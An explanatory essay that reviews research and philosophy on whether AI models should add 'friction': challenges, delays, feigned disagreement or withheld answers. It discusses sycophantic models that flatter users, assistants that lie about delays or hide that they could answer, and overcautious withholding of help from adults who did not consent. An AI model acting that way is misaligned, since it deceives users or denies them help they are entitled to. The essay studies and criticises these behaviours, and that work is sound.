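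People also learned after each claim whether they had been right, and this may have taught them which adviser to distrust. The tenant gets no feedback about the lease until the flatmate refuses to pay the fee. Because the direct advice always rested on correct evidence, the experiment couldn't show whether any of the other styles would protect people from advice that is confident but wrong. Even if misleading advice worked, an assistant would have to deceive its users to give it.

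Socratic questions didn't improve accuracy, and people took 18 seconds longer over each claim than with direct advice. Step-by-step explanations took about 12 extra seconds and produced one of the largest gains. These comparisons also rest on five claims per style, but they fit the participants' comments. Many disliked having to answer questions. In another style, the questions followed a correct statement. One participant said these questions only made them doubt themselves, so they stopped reading them and relied on the statement.

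### Who accepts friction

People may also resist friction because they feel pushed. Psychologists call this reactance, the urge to resist pressure that seems to threaten one's freedom. Someone who values working fast may take a compulsory pause as an attack on how they work, and resist it even if they would gladly have checked the answer unprompted.

Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026), in *Drag or Traction*, suggest reactance as an explanation for what they saw among six designers aged 22 to 30. The designers worked with an AI in seven-minute sessions to come up with products for students. The AI first presented its ideas normally, then hid every second word, then revealed the text one word at a time, and finally described its ideas in cryptic metaphors. The task had no wrong answers to catch, so these changes were meant to stop the designers from settling on the AI's ideas too early.

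Four of the designers used the obstacles. They picked keywords out of the broken text, thought of their own ideas while they waited, and mostly treated the metaphors as puzzles. The other two resisted, including one who had copied the AI's ideas word for word when there were no obstacles. She said of the obstacles, "I want it to give me the ideas so I can move on." Kocaballi and colleagues conclude that the people who most need friction are the least likely to accept it.

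That would add to the doubts about friction on request. But the conclusion rests largely on one designer, and it was the researchers who judged that she needed friction. Copying an idea may be a sensible way to finish a seven-minute exercise.

The researchers also propose that people tire of friction as the effort adds up. Their example is the other designer who resisted. He gave up at the metaphors, saying they hurt his brain. However, the metaphors, which everyone got last, may simply have been the hardest to use. The researchers write that he had adapted to the earlier obstacles, but in their own table he is listed as rejecting those too, so he may have disliked friction from the start.

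Fatigue is still a reasonable worry, because people use assistants every day. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, mentions alert fatigue among doctors, in which frequent warnings lose their effect. It also cites findings that cognitive forcing can make people defer to a machine more. Nobody in these experiments used an obstructive assistant for weeks, so the experiments can't show how quickly users would start clicking through its questions.

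Buçinca and colleagues tested a version in which people chose whether to see the AI's suggestion. They hoped the choice would reduce reactance, the resistance that unrequested advice can provoke when it contradicts a person's first idea. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) also links reactance to choosing whether to engage with cognitive forcing. In Buçinca's experiment, people didn't rate the optional version significantly better than the compulsory ones, perhaps because a button that reveals a suggestion gives them little freedom, and a 30-second wait with a plausible excuse didn't feel like pressure.

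### Friction in everyday conversations

People already put up with a lot of friction that nobody designed. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026, using an Anthropic tool in which a model labels conversations without the researchers seeing them. They counted anything that slowed a user's progress as friction, including vague requests, misunderstandings and wrong answers, and found it in 49.7% of conversations.

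The user alone was the source of the problem in 19.4% of these cases, usually because the request left something out, and the model alone in 38.6%. In the other 42%, the user's and the model's problems compounded each other, for example when a vague request led the model to misread what the user wanted.

Users took steps to deal with the friction in 78.7% of these conversations. About half corrected the misunderstanding directly or supplied what was missing, and 22.3% reworded the request. Challenging the model's reasoning led to a productive outcome 81.5% of the time, while rewording tended to work less well. Some users changed the subject or pressed the model to drop a refusal, which looks more like reactance.

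"Productive" here means that the model labelled the conversation as containing clarification, refinement or learning. Nobody tested the users afterwards. People who start a disagreement with an AI have usually noticed a problem, whereas people who over-rely on it have failed to notice one. The figures therefore show that people will do extra work to get what they came for, but not that they would accept extra work for the sake of their own judgment.

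They do help in deciding where to put friction. Users took the AI's output unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial tasks, but in only 13% of those where mistakes would have severe consequences. Most people seem to take more care when mistakes would matter more, so a compulsory check would often interrupt someone who was already checking. But on the most serious tasks, people revised and criticised the output less than on somewhat less serious ones, and more often just asked for explanations. Some of them may not have known enough to judge the output.

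### What honesty costs in approval

An assistant may lose some approval by being accurate, even if it adds no obstacles. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini with one instructed to put accuracy before agreement and two instructed to be sycophantic. The study first tested them on factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers. The accurate version still answered correctly 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6%, and the more sycophantic of the other two 8.7%.

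In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, the accurate version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. People also found the accurate version less respectful, although it was instructed to be respectful.

People rated the models on matters of opinion and never saw the tests on which the accurate version did well, so their ratings don't show that they prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain also couldn't separate the effect of disagreement from that of a cooler tone. If tone caused most of the gap, a developer could close most of it without giving up any accuracy.

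The accurate version was closer to a plain honest assistant than to one that adds friction, although it pointed out flaws in people's reasoning. If people find even that somewhat disrespectful, they would probably be less willing to put up with deliberate obstacles. But the sycophantic versions didn't get significantly better ratings than the ordinary one, and people exchanged about as many messages with the accurate version as with the others. In Ibrahim's experiment, too, only a little over half of people chose the agreeable chatbot, so a large minority wanted something else.

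In another study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from the same four versions. Those who had the accurate version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the ordinary version, but their final emails were not measurably better. Most people could already do this task fairly well, so the result may not apply to harder tasks.

### What makes friction tolerable

People are more likely to tolerate friction if they can see the reason for it. Sabouri and colleagues call this making friction "legible". Kocaballi and colleagues suggest a message such as "This tool shows fragments to help you build ideas, not copy them", so that users don't think the program is broken. Neither study tested whether an explanation changes how people respond, but a specific explanation can tell people what to check, which a general reminder to think critically does not. For example, if the assistant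 asks the tenant to read clause 7 because the fee depends on who "the charging party" is, the tenant knows what to look for.

Users should also be able to skip the obstacle, because if they can't, they can still leave for another assistant. But the people most inclined to copy an answer will probably be the first to skip. A developer could make skipping easy but not automatic, for example by putting the question above the answer and leaving both on the screen. That would protect fewer people than a compulsory pause, but it would inconvenience everyone else very little.

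Timing has the best experimental support of the three. In *AI Watchdog*, a warning at the moment of manipulation changed what people did, but a briefing beforehand didn't significantly reduce how often they followed the chatbot. Good timing also means interrupting rarely, so people have less reason to tire of the questions or learn to ignore them.

An assistant can time a warning about its own mistakes only if it suspects them. When it isn't sure how to read the lease, an honest answer would say so anyway. Over-reliance does the most damage when the assistant is confidently wrong, and then it has no doubt to prompt a warning. It can still decide when to warn based on what is at stake. For example, it could answer the question about the fee straight away, and ask the tenant to check the clause only when they are about to send the flatmate a bill.

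## Is it paternalistic to make help harder?

Suppose the assistant refuses to write the bill for the late fee until the tenant has read clause 7. The pause might prevent a mistake, but the tenant didn't ask for it and could reasonably object to a computer program deciding when they need to be careful. Philosophers call this kind of interference paternalism and disagree about what makes it wrong and when it is justified.

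### Dworkin's three conditions

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. A person acts paternalistically if they interfere with someone's liberty or autonomy without that person's consent, and only because they believe it will be good for that person. Autonomy here roughly means running your life by your own judgment. The definition covers omissions as well as acts, so not giving an answer can count.

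Withholding help best fits the definition of paternalism. Dworkin's clear examples of interference include imposing requirements on people and withholding information they have a right to. An assistant that replies "Write the first line yourself, then I'll help" imposes a requirement. That requirement is paternalistic if the user didn't ask to be taught and the only reason for it is that the effort will do them good. Bondy (2024) discusses a narrower idea, epistemic paternalism, or interfering in someone's inquiry so that they end up knowing or understanding more. Giving hints instead of answers is an obvious example.

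A developer could reply that nobody has a right to an answer from its assistant. Dworkin considers a similar case, in which a father thinks one of his children is bad with money, so he leaves that child's inheritance to a sibling to spend in the child's interests. The child had no legal claim to the money, and Dworkin doubts that the father has interfered with the child's liberty or autonomy. The comparison is weaker when people pay for the assistant and its developer advertises that it answers questions. Still, holding back an answer is a fairly mild interference, especially when another assistant would give it.

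A challenge that comes with the finished draft barely interferes, because the tenant can ignore it. If the tenant has to reply before seeing the draft, the assistant is also withholding the draft.

Sincere disagreement doesn't take anything away from the user either. If the assistant tells the tenant, "I think this message is a mistake, because you want the money by Friday," the tenant can accept or reject that reason and still decides what to send. So sincere disagreement usually doesn't meet Dworkin's interference condition.

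Whether friction is paternalistic also depends on the motive, particularly in quarrels. When a user complains about a flatmate, an assistant might ask whether the flatmate has explained himself. If it asks for the flatmate's sake, it isn't being paternalistic, because it is protecting someone else. A developer who defends friction this way avoids the charge of paternalism but has to justify an assistant that works partly for people other than its user.

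### When giving reasons is disrespectful

Some philosophers think that even giving someone good reasons can be paternalistic. George Tsai argues that this happens when people offer reasons because they don't trust the other person to notice or weigh them alone. The advice can then be insulting and intrusive. If an assistant explained to a 40-year-old tenant that people dislike rudeness, the tenant would be right to feel patronised, even though the statement is true.

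*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees that giving reasons can be objectionable, but holds that it is wrong when it goes against the other person's will. This view is easier for a developer to act on. Any default challenge involves some distrust, since the developer expects some users to have overlooked something, but an assistant can stop when a user says they don't want to hear more.

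Keeping quiet can also be disrespectful. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley argues that offering people reasons is an essential way of recognising that they can reason. He concludes that we have a duty, which stronger considerations can override, not to let distrust of others stop us from trying to persuade them about moral matters. A developer that trained its assistant to write users' angry messages without comment, because it assumed angry people never listen, would be treating those users as beyond reason.

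In *Asking before Arguing?*, Stevens and Casey consider whether we need people's consent before arguing with them. They worry that people can't directly choose what to believe, so an argument they understand may change their minds whether they want it to or not, and one changed belief can change many others. But if every argument therefore needed consent, asking for consent would need consent too, because the request also tells the listener something. Stevens and Casey reject the conclusion that every argument needs consent. They point out that an argument is openly offered as a reason, which gives the listener "due notice" to examine it, while a story can change someone's beliefs without that warning.

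This notice can fail, especially with people who are distraught or who already agree with the conclusion, since those who agree tend not to examine the argument. This suggests that a flattering argument for sending the angry message may threaten the tenant's autonomy more than an honest argument against it.

Stevens and Casey also separate mundane arguments from momentous ones. Mundane arguments are often about how to achieve a goal someone already has, such as "He'll pay sooner if you're polite." Momentous ones concern a person's identity, view of the world or central projects, and we should normally get permission before making them. "You seem to fall out with everyone you live with" is probably momentous. When someone says they don't want to hear an argument, Stevens and Casey think we should usually respect that, even if we didn't need permission to raise it.

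### When friction becomes deception

Dworkin's encyclopedia entry defines a lie as an assertion that the speaker doesn't believe, made so that the listener will believe it or at least think the speaker does. Feigned disagreement fits this definition even if it doesn't change the tenant's mind, because it is meant to make the tenant think the assistant objects. A label such as "Here is what he might say" removes the deception, but Nemeth's experiments suggest it also makes the disagreement less effective.

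An assistant that says it can't solve a problem that it could solve is lying. The message in Buçinca's experiment that blamed a deliberate 30-second wait on image processing was also a lie. An assistant could also deceive without saying anything false, by giving a vague answer and letting the user assume that it has nothing better. Hiding the refusal makes the interference worse, because a student who thinks there is no answer has no reason to look elsewhere and can't consent to withholding they don't know about.

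Deception can benefit the person deceived. In Dworkin's example, a doctor prescribes a placebo, and the patient feels better even though the lie has distorted their reasoning about what to take. Misleading advice meant to make people more careful, which Sabouri and colleagues tested, also deceives people for their own benefit. Dworkin allows that strong enough reasons can justify a lie. But such reasons are hard to imagine for homework or a rent dispute, and if a company lies to users for their own good, they have less reason to believe its honest answers.

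### The case against imposing friction

Dworkin's earlier essay, also called *Paternalism*, starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that nobody is justified in telling an adult not to do as he chooses with his life "for his own benefit." One of Mill's reasons was that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders do, and care more about them. An assistant is an extreme case of an outsider, since it may have read only three sentences about a quarrel that has gone on for a year.

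Mill also thought that a person's way of arranging their life is best because it is their own, even if it isn't the best in itself. If he was right, evidence that friction improves people's decisions wouldn't be enough to justify imposing it.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin defines paternalism as substituting your judgment for someone else's on a matter that is theirs to decide, because you think your judgment is better. A person can do this without restricting anyone's liberty. If a man refuses to help a friend put up shelves because he thinks the friend ought to learn to do it himself, he is acting paternalistically, even though the friend had no right to his help. On this view, whether an assistant is paternalistic when it withholds an answer depends more on its reason for withholding it than on whether the user has a right to it.

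One reply is that distrust needn't be insulting, since everybody reasons badly some of the time. Begon, in *Recent Work on Paternalism*, discusses the response that acting on the distrust is wrong even when it is accurate. A developer may have excellent evidence that students copy answers, but if the students' autonomy rules out acting on that evidence against their wishes, better evidence won't justify doing so.

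Jonathan Parry's theory leads to a similar conclusion. According to LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), he argues that we have a right to control how others use our good, just as we do with our bodies and property, so someone who benefits us without adequately consulting our will is trespassing. On this view, a company could wrong its users by making them better at reasoning without asking them first.

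Friction could also do the most harm to the people who most need help. Ten extra minutes are a much bigger burden for a carer writing to a benefits office between shifts than for someone with a free evening. Somebody writing in their third language may be unable to produce the first draft that the assistant requires. People with better skills can meet the requirement quickly or find a way round it, and people with more money can pay a tutor or a lawyer instead.

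A company that misjudges when to ask an awkward question also affects all its users, whereas a friend who does so annoys one person. If a new default took 20 seconds a day from each of 100 million people, they would together lose more than half a million hours a day.

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) worries that AI systems which steer people towards supposedly better choices will produce an "autocomplete for life", in which people's priorities come less and less from themselves. He also thinks that people discover the truth partly by trying different things and adapting separately, and that a single system guiding everybody would inhibit this. Similarly, Cai and colleagues think today's polite assistants rest on a "latent paternalism" that assumes what is good for some is good for all. An assistant that challenged everybody would be open to the same criticism.

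Koralus's own remedy is an AI that asks open-ended questions, as Socrates did. But if a company imposed those questions on everyone, it would again be deciding when people should stop and think. His proposal is easier to defend if users can decline the questions.

### Choices people make in ignorance or anger

One reply to these objections is that a person may not really have chosen what they are about to do. The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended what he called soft paternalism. As Begon explains it, we shouldn't interfere with an adult's voluntary choices, whatever the consequences, but we may protect people from harm from their involuntary choices. Mill's example is a person about to step onto a rotten bridge. We may stop them to make sure they know it's rotten, but if they know and still want to cross, soft paternalists would let them.

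Feinberg considers a choice less voluntary if the person is coerced, doesn't know the relevant facts, is in a disturbed emotional state, reasons badly or hasn't thought carefully. The tenant could meet most of these conditions. They have mistaken eleven days for three weeks, are furious, and have thought about the message for about a minute.

This is a good defence of a brief interruption to correct the dates and perhaps ask about the flatmate's wages. But once the tenant knows the facts and has considered the question, soft paternalists have to respect the decision to send the message, so they couldn't justify keeping the draft back until morning.

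Critics say soft paternalism allows too much. Few decisions are fully voluntary, so a determined developer could find a defect in almost any request. People can also value acting on impulse, as the philosopher Richard Arneson points out. Checking whether a choice is voluntary is itself an interference, and Feinberg wrote that "there is no such thing as a 'trivial interference' with personal sovereignty." An assistant also has less information than a passer-by at the bridge. It can't tell whether the tenant has just lost their temper or has been considering the message all week.

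Assistants could save the checks for serious harm. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes treating assistants as fiduciaries, people such as lawyers or trustees who must put a client's interests before their own. When a request seems to conflict with the user's interests, the paper suggests weighing how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it falls on other people. By these standards, a rude text message would seldom justify more than a question. The paper also treats a fiduciary as an adviser who respects the user's autonomy, rather than as a moral authority.

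### What people want to want

A student may want the answer to a problem and also want to be someone who works problems out. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. His best-known example is an addict who wants a drug but wishes not to want it.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI. It describes preferences as layered. Immediate preferences are especially strong when people face temptation, effort or delay, but people also have goals, values and preferences about which motives should guide them. An assistant that learns only from what people choose in the moment may therefore serve the student's wish to finish and ignore their wish to learn. Advocates of friction can argue that withholding the answer serves a preference the student already has.

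That works only if the student really has the second-order desire, and someone who copies an answer may not. Developers could justify nearly any restriction if they could rely on whatever they thought users would want on reflection, so the assistant needs to hear about the desire from the user.

People can also commit themselves in advance. In a savings scheme called Save More Tomorrow, employees agree to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. Similarly, if a student tells an assistant on Sunday not to give answers that week, the assistant isn't being paternalistic on Dworkin's definition when it withholds them, because the student has consented.

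But it is harder to say what the assistant should do when the same student demands an answer on Thursday. The student was calmer when deciding on Sunday, but may not have anticipated Thursday's problem. An appendix to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) sets out several ways of deciding in advance, first described by Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A rule settles nearly everything beforehand, so it will cover some cases it shouldn't and miss some it should. A presumption holds unless particular circumstances arise. "No answers this week" is a rule, while "No answers, unless the calculation is only one step in another problem" is a presumption. The presumption would let the student get the value of an integral for their physics homework. It would also make cheating easier, but a student who chose it would have accepted that risk.

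Advance consent can have unforeseen effects. Users who ask for short answers haven't asked the assistant to make choices for them, but their request can lead it to do so. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested five models on 20 choices that depend on the user's own priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. When the user's stored preferences were neutral, the models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in at most 3% of answers. When the preferences included a request for short answers, the rate ranged from 3% for one model to 38% for another.

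A stored preference for being challenged could cause similar trouble. A user who asks for tough criticism of an essay in March may not want it on a condolence letter in June. Consent to friction should therefore apply only to a particular purpose or period, and the assistant should say when it is acting on an old instruction.

### Nudges and boosts

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein offer a milder kind of paternalism. A nudge, as they define it, predictably affects what people do by changing how they see their options, without removing any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. An employer nudges staff by enrolling them in a pension scheme they can leave, and a cafeteria nudges customers by putting fruit at eye level.

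A question above the tenant's draft could be a nudge, because the tenant can easily ignore it. Withholding the draft is harder to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that advocates of nudging want influences to be easy to avoid, so they don't count making a choice very difficult or costly as a nudge.

Nudges raise a transparency problem because they often work without people noticing. In one experiment, a picture of eyes above an office coffee machine increased payments, though most workers hadn't noticed it or hadn't connected it with paying. But openness doesn't necessarily spoil the effect. In a study of decisions about end-of-life care, a default worked just as well when the researchers disclosed that they had chosen it because defaults usually work. Developers therefore have little excuse for hiding why an assistant asks a question.

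Some nudges also rely on poor reasoning and leave it unchanged. An employee who stays in a pension scheme out of inertia is no less prone to inertia afterwards. Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff contrast nudges with "boosts", which build skills that people can use for their own purposes. For example, a boost might teach patients to understand medical statistics. A boost needs the person's cooperation, and its benefits should last after the teaching stops. Boosting is probably the best description of what most advocates of withholding help hope to achieve.

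But withholding help is a boost only if people become more capable. In the Turkish trial, students who got hints from GPT Tutor did no better in the exam than students who had only their books. Boosts also need people's cooperation, since it is hard to teach someone who is trying to avoid the lesson, so they are a better argument for friction on request than for friction by default.

### If every default influences people

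Advocates of friction can also argue that developers already influence users, since preference training tends to make assistants agreeable. According to *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), rewarding affirmation teaches models to confuse emotional support with endorsing what the user believes. Since every assistant influences its users in some way, it might seem best to choose the influences that help people most.

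Sunstein makes a more general version of this argument, that nudges are inevitable because people always choose in some setting that influences them. Koralus accepts that some choices must have a default, but denies that deliberate steering is therefore inevitable. He draws an analogy with old cities, many of which grew without an overall plan, and sees nothing to gain by calling that urban planning. He also notes that people often choose much the same thing however the options are presented, and cites researchers who, after correcting for the tendency to publish positive results, found no remaining evidence that nudges work.

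The comparison with cities doesn't help much here, because developers train their assistants deliberately, so the result didn't simply grow. A developer has to choose some default, but some defaults are easier to justify. It can justify a plain answer by pointing out that the user asked for one, but to justify withholding that answer, it also needs a view about what is good for the user and some right to act on that view. Developers who add friction therefore bear the burden of proof, though they can sometimes meet it.

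### Three cases

When a school gives a 14-year-old a mathematics assistant that offers only hints, withholding answers is much easier to justify than it would be with an adult. Mill put the burden of proof on anyone who interferes with an adult, but when the person is a child, he put it on anyone who objects to the interference. Shiffrin doesn't consider it paternalistic to treat children as children. The school is also responsible for teaching the pupil, and a teacher can step in when the hints aren't working.

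The school still has obligations, especially because the pupil can't choose another tool. It should have evidence that the hints help, tell pupils that the assistant is holding back answers, and make sure they can get more help when they are stuck. It also matters how the delay ends. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) compares an AI that becomes available once the user has engaged with the task with one that becomes available after a similar wait, whatever the user does. A pupil can end the first kind of delay by working, but not the second. The school's authority to withhold answers also doesn't extend to questions such as how to treat a burn, which the assistant should answer directly.

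Suppose a woman learning Spanish has told her assistant to make her try each sentence before it translates. She has consented, so this isn't paternalistic. The main difficulty is working out what she consented to. If she asks from a pharmacy in Seville how to say that she is allergic to penicillin, the assistant should translate immediately. If she says "just tell me" during an ordinary lesson, it could remind her once of her instruction and then answer. It should withhold the translation for longer only if she has asked it to, and even then she needs a way to end the arrangement.

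Finally, suppose the landlord wants a letter from the tenant by midnight explaining why half the rent is missing. The tenant writes slowly and starts work at six. They haven't asked to learn to write such letters, and a delay could make them miss the deadline. The assistant has no good reason to make them attempt a draft first, even if they might learn a lot from it.

The assistant should still be honest about the letter. Suppose the tenant wants to write that the unpaid half is none of their concern, but the lease makes both tenants liable for the whole rent. The assistant should point out the liability, because the tenant would plainly want to know, and it can do so in a sentence below the draft. If the tenant also wants to accuse the flatmate of stealing, the assistant may have reason to ask what the evidence is. That would mainly protect the flatmate, so it wouldn't be paternalistic.

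Even remarks that sound respectful can get in the way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI can disempower people, lists ways an assistant can return a decision to its user, such as asking "What matters most to you here?" or saying "This is ultimately your decision to make." These replies are useful when someone wants the assistant to run their life. But the tenant has already decided to send a letter, so asking what matters most would only slow them down. And if the tenant asked whether the letter was a good idea, replying "What feels right to you?" would withhold the opinion they asked for.

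### When each kind of friction is defensible

An assistant can disagree without asking permission if the disagreement is sincere and the user would probably want to know. It should limit its comments to the plan in question, give its reasons and stop if the user asks it to. Before raising something very serious, such as the tenant's habit of falling out with people, it should ask whether the tenant wants to discuss it.

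A challenge is defensible without consent if it is an honest question or a labelled counterargument, appears with the answer and is easy to ignore. The assistant should also have some reason to think that the user has missed something or that a mistake would be serious. Otherwise it will often insult people who have already thought it through. Harsher challenges need consent in advance. Winecoff (2025), in *Artificial Sweeteners*, recommends designing them with the people they would affect and, for users with mental health problems, with clinicians and patients. That would help a company learn what its users want, but it wouldn't mean that each user had consented.

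An assistant normally needs an adult's consent to withhold help from them, and to withhold it from a child, it needs a school or parent with a good educational reason. Either way, it should say that it is holding something back. Kocaballi and colleagues point out that an easy way out of friction may defeat its purpose, but that people may feel less need for one if they can see what the friction is for. An adult who has asked for friction can also decide how hard it should be to turn off.

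There is a narrow exception for an irreversible act that could seriously harm the user. If a user tells an assistant to transfer their savings to someone who looks like a fraudster, the assistant may pause to make sure the user knows the risk. This is like stopping someone at the rotten bridge, and the pause is justified only for as long as it takes to warn the user and hear their answer.

An assistant shouldn't pretend to disagree with a user who thinks the disagreement is sincere, or hide that it could answer a question. Users who want a staged opponent or a tutor that holds back answers can ask for one.

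## How beneficial friction could be defined and measured

An assistant that challenges people only when it has a good reason needs a standard for what counts as one. The right standard depends on how much a challenge helps people who have missed something and how much it bothers people who haven't. A developer could measure both, though most existing tests of assistants measure something else.

### A definition that a trial can test

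The definition of productive friction can be written as a sum:

net benefit = later outcome with friction − later outcome after a plain honest answer − cost in time and annoyance

The later outcome has to come from something the user does without the assistant, because the assistant's help would hide differences in ability. For a student, it could be an exam score a month later. For the tenant, it could be whether the rent arrived and whether the flatmates are still on speaking terms. It should also be an outcome the user cares about. Someone who needs a letter to the landlord by midnight mainly wants that letter to work, so a developer shouldn't count the user writing the next one faster as much of a benefit.

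Comparing friction with a plain, honest answer is just as important. Developers would attribute the benefits of honesty to friction if they compared it with flattery, and the benefits of the AI's explanations if they compared it with no AI at all.

Suppose students who get hints average 64% on a later exam and students who get plain answers average 60%, but the hints take ten minutes longer. The hints are productive only if students value the four extra points more than avoiding the added time and irritation. A developer could estimate how much they value avoiding these by letting them pay to skip an equally long delay that teaches them nothing. What they would pay to skip the hints would also depend on whether they think hints work, which they are bad at judging.

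### When a challenge is worth making

Let p be the chance that the user is mistaken about something that a plain honest answer wouldn't already correct. Let b be the average benefit of a warranted challenge, counting the people who ignore it, and c the cost of a needless one. On average, a challenge then gains p × b and loses (1 − p) × c. It is worth making if the gain is larger, which works out as:

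p > c / (b + c)

If a warranted challenge does five times as much good as a needless one does harm, b is 5, c is 1 and the threshold is one in six, or about 17%. An assistant that sees a 10% chance that the tenant has overlooked something should just write the message. At 30%, it should also ask the question. The earlier estimate from Buçinca's experiment follows the same rule. With b at 19 points and c at 5, forcing people to think does more good than harm only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

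In an invented example, 1,000 people each bring a plan to an assistant, and 100 of the plans are flawed. The assistant challenges 80% of the flawed plans and 15% of the sound ones, which makes 80 warranted challenges and 135 needless ones. With b at 5 and c at 1, the net value is 80 × 5 − 135 × 1 = +265. The challenges do more good than harm overall, even though most of them are needless. Challenging everyone would catch the other 20 flawed plans but raise the number of needless challenges to 900, for a net value of 100 × 5 − 900 × 1 = −400.

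The result depends heavily on the cost of a needless challenge:

| Policy | Warranted | Needless | Net value, c = 0.2 | Net value, c = 1 | Net value, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Challenge selectively | 80 | 135 | +373 | +265 | −5 |
| Challenge everyone | 100 | 900 | +320 | −400 | −2,200 |

Adding a question beside a finished draft probably burdens the user very little, whereas withholding the draft burdens them much more. An assistant with the same ability to spot flawed plans in both cases could therefore be justified in asking the question but not in withholding the draft. The benefit also varies. If the user is about to send their savings to a possible fraudster, the benefit b might be 500 times the burden c, and even a 1% chance of a mistake would justify a warning.

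The rule assumes that every needless challenge does equal harm, but after the tenth one, users may stop reading challenges altogether, including the warranted ones. It also assumes that the assistant's estimates of p are accurate, so that about 30% of the plans it rates at 30% really are flawed. *Room to Reconsider* (2026), which examined how models respond when users challenge them, similarly found that selective interventions could be only as useful as the model's ability to tell when its own answers were right.

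### Why ratings and rates of disagreement mislead

Satisfaction ratings are much easier to collect than later outcomes, but they can miss the most important part of sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people across three studies to read conversations between a chatbot and a user (labelled A in the later studies) and rate the chatbot. The resulting scale has eight statements in three groups. The table shows how each group correlated with readers' other opinions of the chatbot in the second and third studies.

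| Part of the scale | Example | Trust | Intention to use | Quality of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | "Supported A's viewpoint" | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.07 | −0.08, 0.00 |
| Obsequiousness | "Showed excessive flattery" | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.18, −0.23 | −0.27, −0.33 |
| Excitement | "Appeared excited to engage with A" | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.29, 0.32 | 0.26, 0.26 |

Readers rated grovelling chatbots lower and enthusiastic ones higher, but uncritical agreement barely affected their ratings. A developer who relied on ratings like these might remove the grovelling and leave the agreement. These readers were also judging someone else's conversation. In Cheng's experiments on people's own quarrels, participants preferred the chatbot that agreed with them.

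Counting how often an assistant disagrees is no better, because assistants with the same rate can have very different net values. The selective assistant in the invented example challenges 21.5% of users. Another assistant could have the same rate by challenging 215 sound plans and no flawed ones, for a net value of −215. A third could challenge all 100 flawed plans and 115 sound ones, for a net value of +385.

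The Social Sycophancy Scale also has this problem. A chatbot gets a lower sycophancy score if it "Disagreed with A's points" or "Questioned A's assumptions", whether or not A was right. Rehani and colleagues validated the scale with chatbots instructed either to agree with and flatter users or to challenge their views. The scale distinguished these two kinds of chatbot very well, with effect sizes of 2.32 and 1.57, but this doesn't show that it can distinguish flattery from a plain honest answer.

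It can even be hard to tell whether a model has disagreed. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) classified 32,340 replies from 14 models to users who had just disputed their answers. The models validated the user in 85% of replies, for example by apologising or praising the objection, but stuck to their original claim in 65%. Even when they apologised, they kept the claim 59% of the time. Someone judging these replies by tone would think the models had given in far more often than they had.

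Models dropped their claims at rates from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. Alnasser and colleagues don't say whether a higher or lower rate is better, because the objections were scripted and took no account of whether the answer was right. On factual questions, about 96% of the first answers were correct, so keeping the claim was usually right. Explanations and advice can't be checked against an answer key in this way.

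### Benchmarks for sycophancy

A benchmark (a standard set of tests for comparing models) could measure how often an assistant challenges flawed plans and how often it challenges sound ones, which are two of the numbers in the worked example. Most sycophancy benchmarks focus on flawed plans, so an assistant that challenged everyone would score well.

One example is the action endorsement rate from Cheng's study of quarrels. It measures the share of a model's clear verdicts that approve of what the user did. An assistant that disapproved of everything would get a perfect score of zero on posts whose writers other people had judged to be in the wrong. The rate also ignores replies without a verdict, such as an accurate draft of the angry message.

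*ELEPHANT* improves on this by comparing models with people. For each kind of social sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues calculate the share of a model's replies that show it minus the share of human replies that do. On general requests for advice, 11 models validated the user 72% of the time on average, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing 88% of the time, compared with 60%. A score below zero means a model affirms users less than people do. Scores fell below zero when the researchers simply told models to be less validating, and the models stopped affirming users even where it was appropriate.

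The test that presents both sides of a conflict is less balanced, because it counts cases where a model tells both parties they weren't in the wrong but not cases where it blames both. A model that blamed everyone would therefore get a perfect score. On average, the models told both parties they weren't in the wrong in 48% of conflicts. GPT-5 did so in 22%, and the best two models, versions of Claude and Gemini, in 15%. These models date from 2025 or earlier.

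### Measuring over-correction

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, built a benchmark that counts some forms of over-correction as failures. They object that *ELEPHANT* treats warmth as a sign of sycophancy. To show this, they had a model write 50 pairs of equally warm replies. In each pair, one reply reached the conclusion the facts supported and the other just endorsed the user. *ELEPHANT*'s test for validation flagged all 50 of the sound replies and 48 of the others.

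They also had a model write 200 replies that were as cold as possible. One user, who asked how to be less short-tempered with people who were slow to understand, got the reply "Stop treating your comprehension speed as the standard for everyone else." *ELEPHANT*'s test flagged only 2.5% of these replies as validating the user. Pulipaka and colleagues call this close to the best possible score, which is a little unfair because *ELEPHANT* compares models with people, who validated users in 22% of general advice requests. By that comparison, 2.5% would look too low.

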